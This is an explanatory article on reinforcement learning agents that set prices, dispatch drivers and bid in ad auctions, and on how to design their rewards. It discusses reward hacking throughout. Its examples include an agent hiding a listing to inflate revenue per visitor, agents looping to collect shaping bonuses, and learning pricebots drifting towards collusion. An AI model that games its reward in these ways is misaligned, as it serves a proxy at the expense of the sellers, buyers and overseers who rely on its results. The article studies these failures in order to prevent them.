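# Reinforcement learning agents for pricing and logistics in decentralised marketplaces, and how to design their rewards

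## How a marketplace becomes a problem for trial-and-error learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning gives the agent a neural network so that it can handle more situations than anyone could list. The method became well known through games, and companies have since tried it on commercial decisions such as what price to post, which driver to send to which passenger, how much stock to order, and how much to bid for an advertising slot.

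These decisions come in sequence, and each one changes the conditions for the next. A driver who takes a good fare across town is unavailable in the centre half an hour later, and a discount today may leave no stock for the weekend. In their survey *Reinforcement learning for ridesharing*, Qin, Zhu and Ye (2022) argue that rules based on immediate return tend to be short-sighted for this reason. These markets are also decentralised, meaning that independent participants make their own decisions, with or without a platform between them. The agent therefore controls only part of what determines its reward.

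### One seller, one price a day

A seller buys kettles at £20 each and uses a program to set one price every morning. The program is the agent. The state is the information it uses to choose the price, here the number of kettles in stock, recent sales, the cheapest rival's price and the day of the week. The action is the day's price, say a whole number of pounds from £21 to £30. In the evening the agent receives a single number as its reward, here the day's profit. By the next morning the state has changed, with less stock and perhaps a cheaper rival. The policy is the rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. For example, it might set a price of £25 on a Friday when forty kettles are left and the cheapest rival charges £26.

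Researchers model this loop as a Markov decision process, which assumes that the current state includes everything from the past that matters for the future. The kettle seller's list doesn't meet this assumption because it omits the delivery a rival expects tomorrow. Most market applications have similar gaps.

The agent tries to maximise the sum of all future rewards, multiplying each one by a discount factor, γ, for every day of delay. At γ = 0.9, a pound of profit a week from now counts for about 48 pence today, and at γ = 0 only today's profit counts. The value function gives the total discounted reward that the agent expects from a given state onwards, so a steady £20 a day at γ = 0.9 has a value of £200. Q(s, a) estimates the same total if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards.

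Q-learning builds up these estimates from experience. After each day it corrects one of them:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next morning's state, and the maximum is taken over every price a′ the seller could set that morning. Suppose the current estimate for charging £25 is £200. Six kettles sell, so r is £30. The highest of the ten estimates in the new state is £210, which becomes £189 when multiplied by γ. Adding the reward gives £219, which is £19 more than the old estimate. The learning rate α sets the fraction of that gap to add to the old estimate. One good day may be luck, so a cautious α of 0.1 raises the estimate only to £201.90.

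The update uses the agent's own guess about tomorrow, so the agent can learn every evening without waiting for the season to end. But it needs many repetitions to link a late consequence, such as a rival's retaliation, to the price that caused it. The maximum in the update refers to the best price on current estimates, whatever price the agent goes on to charge, so Q-learning can use data that a different policy produced. Qin and colleagues call this off-policy learning. It lets the agent try an odd price now and then (exploration) without corrupting its estimate of the best policy. Without such trials, the agent might never discover that £28 sells as well as £25.

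The formula reflects what the seller wants only through r. If r measures this poorly, the agent will still learn to increase r, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

### What the neural network adds

Basic Q-learning fills in a table with a row for every state and a column for every price the agent can set. Fifty stock levels, seven weekdays and twenty possible rival prices make 7,000 rows, which with ten price columns gives 70,000 entries. A single product repriced daily provides only 365 corrections a year. Tracking a second rival, also with twenty possible prices, would make the table twenty times larger.

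A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and estimates the value of each action. Similar states get similar estimates, so experience with 41 kettles in stock informs the choice at 40. Sridharan and Tesauro point out in *Multi-Agent Q-Learning and Regression Trees for Automated Pricing Decisions* that Q-learning is certain to reach an optimal policy with a lookup table and an unchanging environment. That guarantee doesn't hold with a neural network, and Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists assuming that it does among the common pitfalls. The combination of learning from one's own estimates, using data from another policy and approximating values can make training unstable or make the estimates grow without limit. DQN reduces this risk by training on samples of stored past experience and by estimating future rewards with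 a second copy of the network that is updated only at intervals.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy network assigns a probability to each price, the agent tries prices according to those probabilities, and training raises the probability of prices that earned high rewards. Rewards are noisy, and any price looks better on a busy Saturday. The usual correction is to subtract the reward normally earned in that state, so that training favours a price only if it did better than usual. Actor-critic methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate this baseline for the policy network, which is called the actor. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method of this kind, limits how far the policy can move in one update.

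The choice between the families depends largely on which actions the agent can take. Finding the best of ten prices is easy, but finding the best is hard when a price can take any value or when the agent must price hundreds of routes at once. In work surveyed by Qin and colleagues, Turan and colleagues used PPO for an agent that priced every origin and destination pair in a city and decided where its electric vehicles should go and when they should charge. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), another actor-critic method, has an actor that outputs one exact number, so it suits setting a single price that can take any value in a range.

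### Who owns the agent

The same algorithm serves different masters, depending on how the market works.

On a ride-hailing platform, the platform owns the agent and uses it to steer drivers who work for themselves. An agent that chose for the whole fleet at once would face an unmanageable number of combinations, so researchers often model a single driver, whose state is a place and a time, whose actions are to take a trip or stay idle, and whose reward is the fare. They pool all drivers' trips to train one value function and apply it to every driver; a conventional assignment program can then pair drivers with passengers. The "driver agent" in this literature is therefore a modelling convenience that no driver owns. According to Qin and colleagues, the usual aims are total driver income and service quality. Total income does not reflect how the money is divided among drivers or what an individual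 driver would rather do. The platform also cannot observe when a driver plans to go home or who is about to cancel. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes how the dispatcher at DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, relies on a separate model to estimate the chance that a trip will go ahead. A platform can also steer passengers through the fare it quotes, and since drivers' pay usually follows the fare, changing it affects drivers too.

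Sellers on a shopping platform are in the same position as the kettle seller. Each owns an agent that is rewarded only for its owner's profit, regardless of what buyers save or rivals earn, and nobody is responsible for the combined result. The agent can see posted prices but not rivals' costs, stock or repricing rules, and it might not learn how many shoppers looked and left without buying.

The remaining arrangement is a market of bidding agents with no central planner, such as haulage firms that compete for loads or advertisers that compete for slots. An auction picks winners from the bids, but nobody works out who ought to win. In principle every bidder owns its agent, but in online advertising the platform often runs the agent and the advertiser supplies the money, so the agent's owner is not the party whose money is at stake. Rawat reports that at Meta the outcome depends on every competing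 campaign in the auction, while the agent observes only figures on its own campaign, such as the share of the budget spent and the average past bid. Its reward is the value of the auctions it wins, and does not count the losses of bidders it outbids or the higher prices it makes others pay.

Results from Alibaba's advertising auctions show the effect of that omission. An agent that ignored its competitors raised purchases per unit of cost by 35.04 per cent when ten advertisers with separate keywords used it, and by 6.29 per cent when a thousand competing advertisers did. The two trials involved different advertisers, so competition need not explain the whole drop. A more reliable comparison comes from within the larger trial, where the gain rose to 13.01 per cent once each agent's reward also included the purchases won by all advertisers together. Alibaba could make that change because it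 ran all the agents, but separate firms would have little reason to reward their own agents for competitors' purchases.

### The pricebots of 2000

Research on learning agents in markets goes back to the first years of online retail. Programs that compare prices across shops, called shopbots, were spreading, and Greenwald and Kephart's *Shopbots and Pricebots* predicted that sellers would respond with pricebots, programs that set prices automatically. The online bookseller Books.com already ran a simple one, which slightly undercut the lowest price at Amazon, Barnes & Noble and Borders.

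Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, simulated a market in which five sellers of an identical product, which cost nothing to make, all used pricebots, programs that set prices automatically. Half the buyers compared all prices, a quarter compared two, and a quarter took the first seller they tried. One type of pricebot had full information about buyers and rivals' prices and chose the price that would earn the most until the next price change. Five of these undercut one another until the price fell to about 0.02, compared with the 0.5 a monopolist would charge. It was then more profitable to return to 0.5 and sell only to buyers who did not compare, and the price war began again. A much simpler pricebot kept moving its price in one direction until profit fell, then reversed. Five of these earned more on average, 0.0387 each against 0.0337. But a single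 well-informed pricebot among four simple ones earned 0.0690, so each seller had a reason to switch, even though they would all earn less if everyone did.

Neither type looked ahead. A seller using Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.5 against one well-informed rival learned to end the price war early. Once the rival's price fell below about 0.2, the learner cut its own price straight to 0.037, and the rival's best reply was to return to 0.5. The learner's average profit rose from 0.0892 to 0.1089, and the rival's rose to 0.1076.

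When both sellers used Q-learning, prices never fell below 0.44 and profits reached 0.1254 and 0.1171, an early hint of what economists now study as algorithmic collusion. The two policies never quite settled, because both sellers kept making small adjustments even as one held a clear advantage. In *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots*, Kephart and Tesauro (2000) found no counterpart to this behaviour when an agent learns alone. Kephart and colleagues were also limited by computing power. They judged lookup tables unworkable with three or more sellers, and the neural networks they tried were slow to train and inaccurate even with two.

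### Why a live market is harder than a game

Faster computers and better networks have since removed much of that last obstacle, but they have done less about the others. The pricebots learned in a simulation where buyers never changed and a ruinous price lost nobody any money. A game makes learning easier in similar ways, because its rules are fixed and an agent can replay it without real losses as often as the computing budget allows.

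Exploration costs money in a live market. Meta does not put half-trained bidding agents on live traffic because, according to Rawat, even slightly poor bids could lose millions of dollars within hours. Instead, it gathered training data by adding small random variations, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, to its existing system's bids. Even this reduced performance by about half a per cent over two weeks on a fraction of the traffic. The resulting agent improved the platform's main measure by 0.16 to 0.17 per cent in live tests, so the gain has to last to make up for the loss during exploration.

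Experience is also scarce. Rawat simulated a small market for 500 periods, about sixteen months of daily decisions, and measured how much less profit each method earned than the best possible policy. Table-based Q-learning fell short by 842 to 991 units, depending on market conditions, while a method that fitted a demand equation by least squares fell short by 4 to 6. The comparison favours the second method, because Rawat gave it the correct form of the demand curve and the true costs, which no real seller has. It still shows how much profit an agent can lose by starting without any economic knowledge.

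Demand also changes over time. Qin and colleagues found that ride-hailing systems in live use were generally trained on past data and then stayed fixed until the next release. Such a system can learn the Monday rush hour, but it responds poorly to a concert or a blocked road. Slower changes are even harder to handle. If long waits gradually drive passengers to another app, the loss comes months after the decisions that caused it, but many of these agents add up their rewards over only a single day.

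The other participants adapt too. The guarantee for Q-learning holds only if the environment doesn't change, but the environment includes rivals who are also learning. The kettle seller's estimate for £25 may be correct in March and wrong in May because the rival has learned how to respond to that price.

A good simulator would ease most of these problems, but one is rarely available. In 2022, Qin and colleagues knew of no public ride-hailing simulator accurate enough for an agent trained in it to be deployed directly. The main difficulty is simulating human behaviour, such as who cancels, who signs off early and who responds to a bonus. Companies that run auctions are better placed. Alibaba had complete logs of its advertising auctions and could replay 200 billion of them with different bids in about two hours. An ordinary seller has records only of its own sales at the prices it charged.

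Early live deployments coped by giving the agent very little to decide. In 2015 China Lodging Group, a budget hotel chain, tried reinforcement learning in five Shanghai hotels. According to Rawat, the agent chose only the average discount (10, 20 or 30 per cent) from a table of 330 entries that managers could read, and a conventional optimiser allocated the rooms. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8 per cent relative to a weighted composite of other Shanghai hotels, which is a large effect, but the sample was small. DiDi's agent supplies one term in an assignment calculation that the company already used, and Meta's tunes about two dozen parameters in an existing bidding formula. Tmall, Alibaba's retail platform, gave its agents more control, letting them set the prices of thousands of products directly in field experiments that began in July 2018.

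## Turning a business aim into a reward

The more decisions a company hands to an agent, the more its choice of reward matters. The kettle seller used the day's profit. That seemingly obvious choice meant deciding whose benefit counts, which quantity measures it, how far ahead to look, what unit to measure it per, and which costs to subtract. The agent receives a proxy reward, which is a measurable stand-in for the designer's true objective. Even in a tiny market, two sensible proxies can lead to different prices.

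### One product, three prices

In an invented example, a seller buys mugs at £6 each and can charge £8, £10 or £12. Every day 100 visitors see the listing, and fewer of them buy at higher prices. Buyers who paid £12 are also less likely to come back, so each brings £1 of later profit, compared with £3 from each buyer who paid £8 or £10.

| Price | £8 | £10 | £12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers a day | 40 | 30 | 22 |
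| Revenue | £320 | £300 | £264 |
| Profit today | £80 | £120 | £132 |
| Later profit from today's buyers | £120 | £90 | £22 |
| Long-run profit | £200 | £210 | £154 |

An agent whose reward is revenue learns to charge £8. If the reward is the day's profit, it learns to charge £12, and if the reward is long-run profit, it learns to charge £10. The learning algorithm works correctly in every case, so more data or a larger network would not bring the prices closer together.

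### Whose benefit, and in what quantity

Suppose the seller lists the mugs on a platform that takes 10 per cent of revenue as commission. The platform earns £32 a day at a price of £8 and £26.40 at £12. After commission, the seller makes a daily profit of £48 at £8 and £105.60 at £12. If the platform offers sellers a pricing agent trained on the platform's own income, this seller gives up £57.60 of profit a day so that the platform can collect another £5.60. Buyers also do best at £8.

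A designer who wants to reward total benefit must decide whose benefit to count. In the simulated market of *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (2026), each seller's agent is rewarded with its own profit, while the overall training objective is the average profit across all sellers. That average leaves out buyers, and it is highest when the sellers together charge what a single monopolist would. A designer who adopts this objective hoping for a healthy marketplace could therefore train the agents to act as a cartel.

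Designers often choose which quantity to reward for convenience. Every sales record contains revenue, whereas calculating profit requires reliable cost figures. However, rewarding revenue favours low prices. Charging £8 instead of £10 raises the mug seller's revenue by £20, but the ten extra mugs sold cost £60, so profit falls by £40.

Some companies want growth as well as profit, so they reward a mixture of the two. *Online Dynamic Pricing of Complementary Products* (2025) gives a formula with a weight α that runs from 0, for profit alone, to 1, for revenue alone. The mixture equals profit plus α times the cost of the goods sold. At α = 0.5, the mug seller's prices of £8, £10 and £12 score 200, 210 and 198, so £10 is best. The scores would be the same if every buyer brought £3 of later profit regardless of the price, because half of the £6 cost is £3. A weight on revenue is therefore an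 implicit assumption about how much later profit a buyer will bring. In this example the assumption is wrong for buyers at £12, who bring only £1. The agent charges £12 if α is below 0.25 and £8 if it is above two-thirds.

### How far ahead to look

If the mug seller's reward covers only the current day, the agent sets a price of £12 and loses £56 of long-run profit a day. Raising the discount factor helps only if the agent can connect later purchases with today's price. For that, the seller's records need to show which customers came back, and the state needs to include information about past customers.

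Zou, Li and Zheng (2026), in *Pricing Today, Shaping Tomorrow*, give the correction an exact form. In their model the best price p is the one that maximises

(p + b) × D(p)

where D(p) is the probability that the visitor buys at that price. The term b, which they call the purchase shadow, is the difference that a purchase makes to expected future revenue. The mug seller has costs, so the equivalent sum is (p − 6 + b) times the number of buyers, and b = 3 gives 200, 210 and 198 again.

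The purchase shadow can also be negative. If a workshop has a backlog, each new order lengthens the delivery time it can offer the next customer, so it should charge more today than the current sale alone would justify. Zou and colleagues simulated such a service 200 times and measured regret, the revenue a method loses compared with a policy based on perfect knowledge of the market. Their method, which learned the purchase shadow from sales, had 41.25 per cent less regret on average than one that accounted for the workload but priced only for the current sale. Their model assumes that a price affects the future only through whether the customer buys, so it doesn't cover a customer who pays £12, resents the price and never returns.

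Commercial systems often ignore what happens after a fixed date. *AIGP* (2026), a pricing system for online retail, bases its reward on return on investment and on whether a product's total sales over 14 days pass certain thresholds. Two weeks is long enough to show whether a promotion merely brought forward next week's sales, but too short to capture most repeat purchases of products such as mugs. Thresholds can also distort prices. An agent just short of a threshold has a reason to cut the price sharply on day 13, and an agent that has just passed one gains little from the next sale.

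A longer window also makes the effect of the agent's price harder to measure. Three months of sales depend on rivals' promotions, holidays and the weather as well as the price, so the agent needs far more data to estimate that effect.

### Per what unit

Ratios make different products comparable. If the reward were in pounds, an agent that prices both televisions and socks would gain little reward from pricing the socks well. *AIGP* therefore scales its reward by product category, and Tmall trained its pricing agents on rewards built from conversion rates. Some ratios are harmless, such as revenue per available room, which is one version of the reward in the hotel simulation of *Market-Alignment Risk in Pricing Agents* (2026). The hotel can't add or remove rooms from one night to the next, so whatever raises this ratio also raises revenue.

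Revenue per visitor becomes a bad reward when the agent can change how many visitors are counted. Suppose the mugs still cost £10, but the agent can also decide who sees the listing. If it shows the listing to all 100 visitors, 30 of them buy, which makes £300 of revenue, or £3 per visitor. If it shows the listing only to 20 loyal visitors, 12 of them buy. Revenue falls to £120, but revenue per visitor rises to £6. An agent rewarded for revenue per visitor will therefore hide the mugs from the other 80 people, 18 of whom would have bought one. The day's profit drops from £120 to £48, and long-run profit drops from £210 to £84.

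The same thing can happen on a ride-hailing platform if the reward is the average fare per completed trip, because the agent can raise the average by not serving short trips.

The mug seller can remove the incentive to hide the listing by dividing by all 100 people who came to the site, whether or not they saw it. Hiding the listing then lowers the ratio from £3 to £1.20. Using total profit as the reward would also work. If a company must keep a ratio that the agent can influence, it can pair it with a total. In *AIGP*, for example, an agent that turned away sales to improve its return on investment would risk missing its sales thresholds.

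### Which costs to subtract

The mug seller's only cost is £6 per mug. Real sellers also pay for storage, deliveries and returns, and they lose business when they run out of stock. If the reward omits a cost, the agent has no reason to avoid it. For example, an agent that manages stock will tend to fill the warehouse if its reward omits storage costs. The reward also needs to include sales, because an agent that is penalised for storage and gets no credit for sales does best by ordering nothing.

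The problem becomes harder when several agents share the work. The used-car dealer in *Two-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Operations* (2026) has one policy for buying cars and another for pricing them. The buying policy receives the profit for the whole period, after holding costs, ordering costs and lost sales. The pricing policy receives a reward for each customer who arrives:

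margin if a car sells − λ₁ × share of holding costs − λ₂ if the dealer has run out

The holding charge discourages the pricing policy from keeping margins high while unsold cars pile up. The penalty for running out discourages it from setting prices too low when cars are scarce.

The designer must choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂, and it is easy to set λ₂ too high. The pricing policy already loses the margin when a customer finds no car, so the penalty should cover only the further harm, such as the chance that the customer never comes back. If the penalty is much larger, the policy can earn the most reward by pricing cars so high that the dealer never runs out. The stock metrics in Alibaba's replenishment work raise a similar question about how much a shortage should count relative to a surplus.

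*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a classification by Pan and colleagues that covers most of these mistakes. An oversized penalty for running out of stock is misweighting, because the reward includes the right terms but gives them the wrong weights. Using revenue as a proxy for profit is an ontological error, because the reward measures the wrong thing. Counting only today's profit is a scope error, which means that the reward measures the right thing over too short a time or too small a part of the business.

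### What makes a reward hackable

In all these cases, a change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the total discounted reward that a policy π can expect under a reward function R₁, and J₂(π) its expected total under R₂. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

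J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are hackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the total for one reward while lowering the total for the other. If no switch does this, they are unhackable. Suppose a mug seller's two reward functions are today's profit and long-run profit. Raising the price from £10 to £12 increases today's profit from 120 to 132 but reduces long-run profit from 210 to 154, so the two are hackable.

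Whether one reward can safely replace another depends as much on the policies available to the agent as on the rewards themselves. When the agent can only choose among three prices, revenue per visitor ranks them in the same order as revenue, so the seller can safely use it instead. Revenue per visitor becomes hackable once the agent can also hide the listing. The company may therefore need to re-examine a reward that has worked well whenever it gives the agent a new action.

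Skalse and colleagues then asked how often an unhackable proxy exists. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order, and a reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same score. Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which means roughly that it includes some policy and every slight variation in how often that policy takes each action. On such a set, two non-trivial reward functions can be unhackable only if they are equivalent.

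The mug seller can see this by trying a simple reward of one point for charging £10 and nothing for any other price. With three fixed prices, this reward is unhackable with respect to long-run profit. £10 is the best price on both measures, and the reward scores £8 and £12 equally, so it doesn't reverse their order. That changes if the agent can mix its prices at random. Charging £10 on one day in ten and £12 on the rest earns an average of 0.1 points and £159.60 of long-run profit a day. Always charging £8 earns no points but makes more profit, £200 a day.

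The theorem holds because of how rewards add up. A policy's expected total reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state multiplied by how often the policy does so. If the agent can adjust these frequencies slightly in any direction, and the two rewards weigh them differently, some adjustment will raise one total and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues showed that the theorem still applies when we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that take the same action almost every time in a given state.

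The original result for finite sets of policies was more hopeful. It stated that there is always a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies must not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they take each action in each state. The condition is needed because, for a seller with only two prices, any reward that distinguishes between them either puts them in the right order, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or in the wrong order, which makes it hackable.

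The theorem means that a proxy can be unsafe even if it resembles or simplifies the true objective. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that chooses which of three equally important rooms to clean. A reward that counts two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic gives the robot a higher score for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms together. Their rule of thumb is that a designer can leave out details that together matter no more than any single detail in the reward. A seller who wants to ignore storage, returns and delivery because each is small should therefore first check how much they matter together. The rule applies only when the robot makes a fixed choice of rooms, because the stricter theorem applies if it can choose at random.

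The theorem is about hackability, which Skalse and colleagues say "is far from a guarantee of hacking". A proxy is hackable if it and the true objective rank just one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the difference is a penny or training would never come near either policy. The definition also counts policies that serve the true objective very well but score badly on the proxy, and training on the proxy is unlikely to find such policies if they are complicated.

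Even a perfect reward would not be enough for an agent that learns in a simulator. If the simulated buyers behave unrealistically, a policy that beats another in the simulator may do worse than it in the market. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies and can persist even on finite ones.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers should limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and validate the result before deployment. A short menu of actions, like the three discounts open to China Lodging's agent, limits the policies. That may not be enough, because the mug example had only three prices and today's profit was still highest at the wrong one.

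### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy, where he observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone relies on them for control. His observation is usually shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Revenue per visitor fits this description well. As long as the mug seller shows the listing to all 100 daily visitors, the ratio is exactly a hundredth of revenue, and years of records would show a perfect correlation between the two. That correlation comes from the seller's practice of showing the listing to everyone, so it disappears when the agent starts choosing which visitors see it.

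Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this idea to define reward hacking differently. They consider the earlier definition too restrictive because, in practice, only a rescaled copy of the true reward would pass. They argue that designers pick a measure that tracks their aim under familiar behaviour. They therefore define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward in the situations and actions that an existing "base policy" produces. Hacking occurs if optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below its level under the base policy. In one of their traffic simulations, higher average speed went with shorter commutes under ordinary driving, but an agent that optimised average speed produced a longer total commuting time than the base policy.

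This definition is easier to apply because a business already has a base policy, which is its current pricing rule. It is also more lenient. Suppose the mug seller already charges £12 and trains an agent on today's profit. The agent keeps the price at £12, so no hacking has occurred under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, even though the seller is still missing out on £56 a day.

Goodhart's law also suggests that a faulty proxy may look good for a while. If training moves the mug price from £8 to £10 and then to £12, today's profit climbs from £80 to £120 to £132. Long-run profit rises from £200 to £210 and then falls to £154. Anyone who checked after the first change would see both figures improve and might conclude that the reward was sound.

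Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested for this pattern in many small artificial environments, such as grids, trees and randomly generated problems. They picked a true reward at random, blended it with another random reward to create proxies of varying quality, and then optimised each proxy progressively harder. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell. Because the rewards were random and the environments tiny, this figure doesn't estimate how likely a retailer's own proxy is to fail, but it shows that the pattern can occur without special circumstances.

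Karwowski and colleagues give a geometric explanation for the fall in true reward. At first the agent has plenty of room to improve, and changes that raise a reasonable proxy usually raise the true reward too. Once the agent reaches the limits of what the environment allows, the remaining ways to raise the proxy may lower the true reward. They also found that the fall was less severe for short-sighted agents. This complicates the case for long horizons, since an agent that plans further ahead can also do more damage when its reward is faulty.

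### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Useful rewards often arrive late. The mug seller's £3 of later profit may come months after the sale, and an agent that manages stock may place dozens of orders before anyone can judge them by the season's profit. Designers therefore add bonuses for intermediate progress, which is called reward shaping, but the agent may learn to collect the bonuses instead of increasing profit.

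Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) use a bicycle on a short track to show how a bonus for progress can keep an agent from its goal. Each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can earn more by repeating this than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar risk for a robot footballer that receives a bonus for getting the ball, because the bonuses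 can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, to indicate how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives on top of the ordinary reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent thus gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it falls back.

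To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the discounted bonuses along a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of s₁ is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The potentials of all later states cancel in the same way, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Shaping also changes the value of action a in state s from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, the best action remains the best. This kind of shaping is therefore one of the few changes to a reward that can't make it hackable.

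In an invented example, the kettle seller's agent orders stock as well as setting prices. The designer assigns a potential of £3 to each kettle in stock and sets γ at 0.9. When stock rises from 20 kettles to 30, the bonus is 0.9 × 90 − 60, or £21. When it falls back to 20, the bonus is 0.9 × 60 − 90, or minus £36. If the designer keeps the £21 bonus for building up stock but leaves out the £36 deduction, the agent can buy ten kettles, sell them at a loss of £1 each and still gain £11 in reward. It can repeat this, and the seller loses £10 each time.

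*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a loop can earn a bonus, contrary to some accounts of the theorem. If every state has a potential of −10 and γ is 0.9, each step adds a bonus of +1, including the steps of a loop. However, the discounted total is 10 for every policy, so the agent gains nothing by looping.

The cancellation fails if training stops after a fixed period, such as a day or a season, because nothing follows to cancel the last potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that setting the potential of every final state to zero fixes this. Without this fix, the agent in the kettle example would have a reason to finish the season with a full warehouse. If leftover kettles have a resale value, the designer should include it in the reward itself.

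Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about how the environment behaves or what the original reward is, only a potential-based bonus for moving between states is certain to preserve the best policy. A different bonus may still be harmless in a particular market, but the designer would have to show that separately, which is easy to get wrong. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method that was supposed to convert any bonus into a potential-based one. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this method could alter the best policy, and proposed shrinking the bonus to zero by the end of training.

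The theorem leaves the choice of potential open, but *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this choice affects how fast the agent learns. The ideal potential would be the value function of the best policy, but nobody has that before training, so a rough estimate can be used instead. In a test on a grid where moves succeeded 80 per cent of the time, Ng and colleagues used the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. A seller might use the profit it normally expects from its current stock.

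In practice, a neural network may not reach the best policy, and the choice of potential can then affect which policy the seller gets. Shaping also does not correct the original reward. If that reward is revenue per visitor, a good potential will only help the agent learn sooner to hide the listing.

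## Training an agent to set prices

*Dynamic Pricing on E-Commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes months-long field experiments in which researchers at Alibaba had agents set real prices on Tmall. The researchers knew of no earlier field experiment that used deep reinforcement learning for pricing, and few detailed public accounts have followed. Much of their work went into finding a reward that the agents could learn from, and revenue per visitor was a serious candidate.

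### What the agents could observe and charge

The agent priced each product separately and could change each price once a day. Liu and colleagues chose a daily interval after talking to pricing managers. A shorter interval would have left less time to see how buyers responded, and frequent changes could have damaged a product's reputation.

The state contained four groups of features. Price features included the discount, any coupons and the price buyers paid. Sales features covered units sold and revenue, and traffic features covered page views, visitors and buyers. Competition features covered customers' comments and the state of similar products. Rival products were therefore represented only as part of the environment, although some of their sellers may also have been using learning agents.

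Liu and colleagues restricted each product's price to between its lowest and highest over a past period. This kept a badly trained agent from charging an absurd price, but it also ruled out any better price outside the range managers had tried.

A DQN agent needs a finite list of actions, so the researchers divided each product's price range into equal bands. For a kettle that has sold for between £21 and £30, ten bands would each be 90 pence wide, and a hundred would be 9 pence wide. Wide bands lump together prices that buyers may respond to differently, while narrow bands leave many actions with few or no examples in the records. The researchers tried 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 bands on past data, and 100 did best.

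A DDPG agent treats the price as a continuous quantity, so what it learns at £25.10 carries over to £25.20. A DQN agent has to divide prices into bands and estimate a separate value for each. On past data, DDPG did better than DQN once it had trained on enough records.

### Learning from managers' past prices

Tmall had no simulator in which to train the agents, and an untrained agent could quickly have lost a lot of money on live products. Liu and colleagues therefore pre-trained the agents on records of prices that specialists and pricing rules had set. They could do this because DQN and DDPG can both learn from data that another policy produced. Each record gave one day's state, the price, the reward that followed and the next day's state, so the agents could in principle learn from past mistakes as well as successes.

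Before launch, the researchers scored each policy on later records, counting a day's reward only if the manager's price was close to the agent's. This rule is biased, since a policy can score well just by agreeing with managers on good days.

China Lodging Group's hotel agent relied more on live experience. Rawat reports that it started from three months of past reservations and then kept experimenting with real bookings. It picked a random discount about one time in ten, always within one step of the current best.

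An agent may have too few past records to learn from. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they trained on each product separately and that slow-selling products may not have provided enough data. For everyday goods, they used 30 days of records, which contain at most 30 daily prices per product, but the DQN agent had 100 price bands to choose from.

Records can also mislead, because managers choose prices with demand in mind. *Learning Deployable Causal Action Geometry under Temporal Non-Stationarity* (2026) describes a newer pricing system on Alibaba's Taobao marketplace and proves that pooling data from different periods can reverse the ranking of two prices. Suppose the mug seller charged £8 on 27 days of a quiet month and £10 on the other three, then did the opposite in a busy month.

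| Daily revenue | Quiet month | Busy month | Average over all recorded days |
|---|---|---|---|
| At £8 | £160 | £480 | £192 |
| At £10 | £150 | £450 | £420 |

A price of £8 brings in more revenue than £10 in both months. But when the months are pooled, average revenue is more than twice as high at £10, because the seller mostly charged £10 when demand was high.

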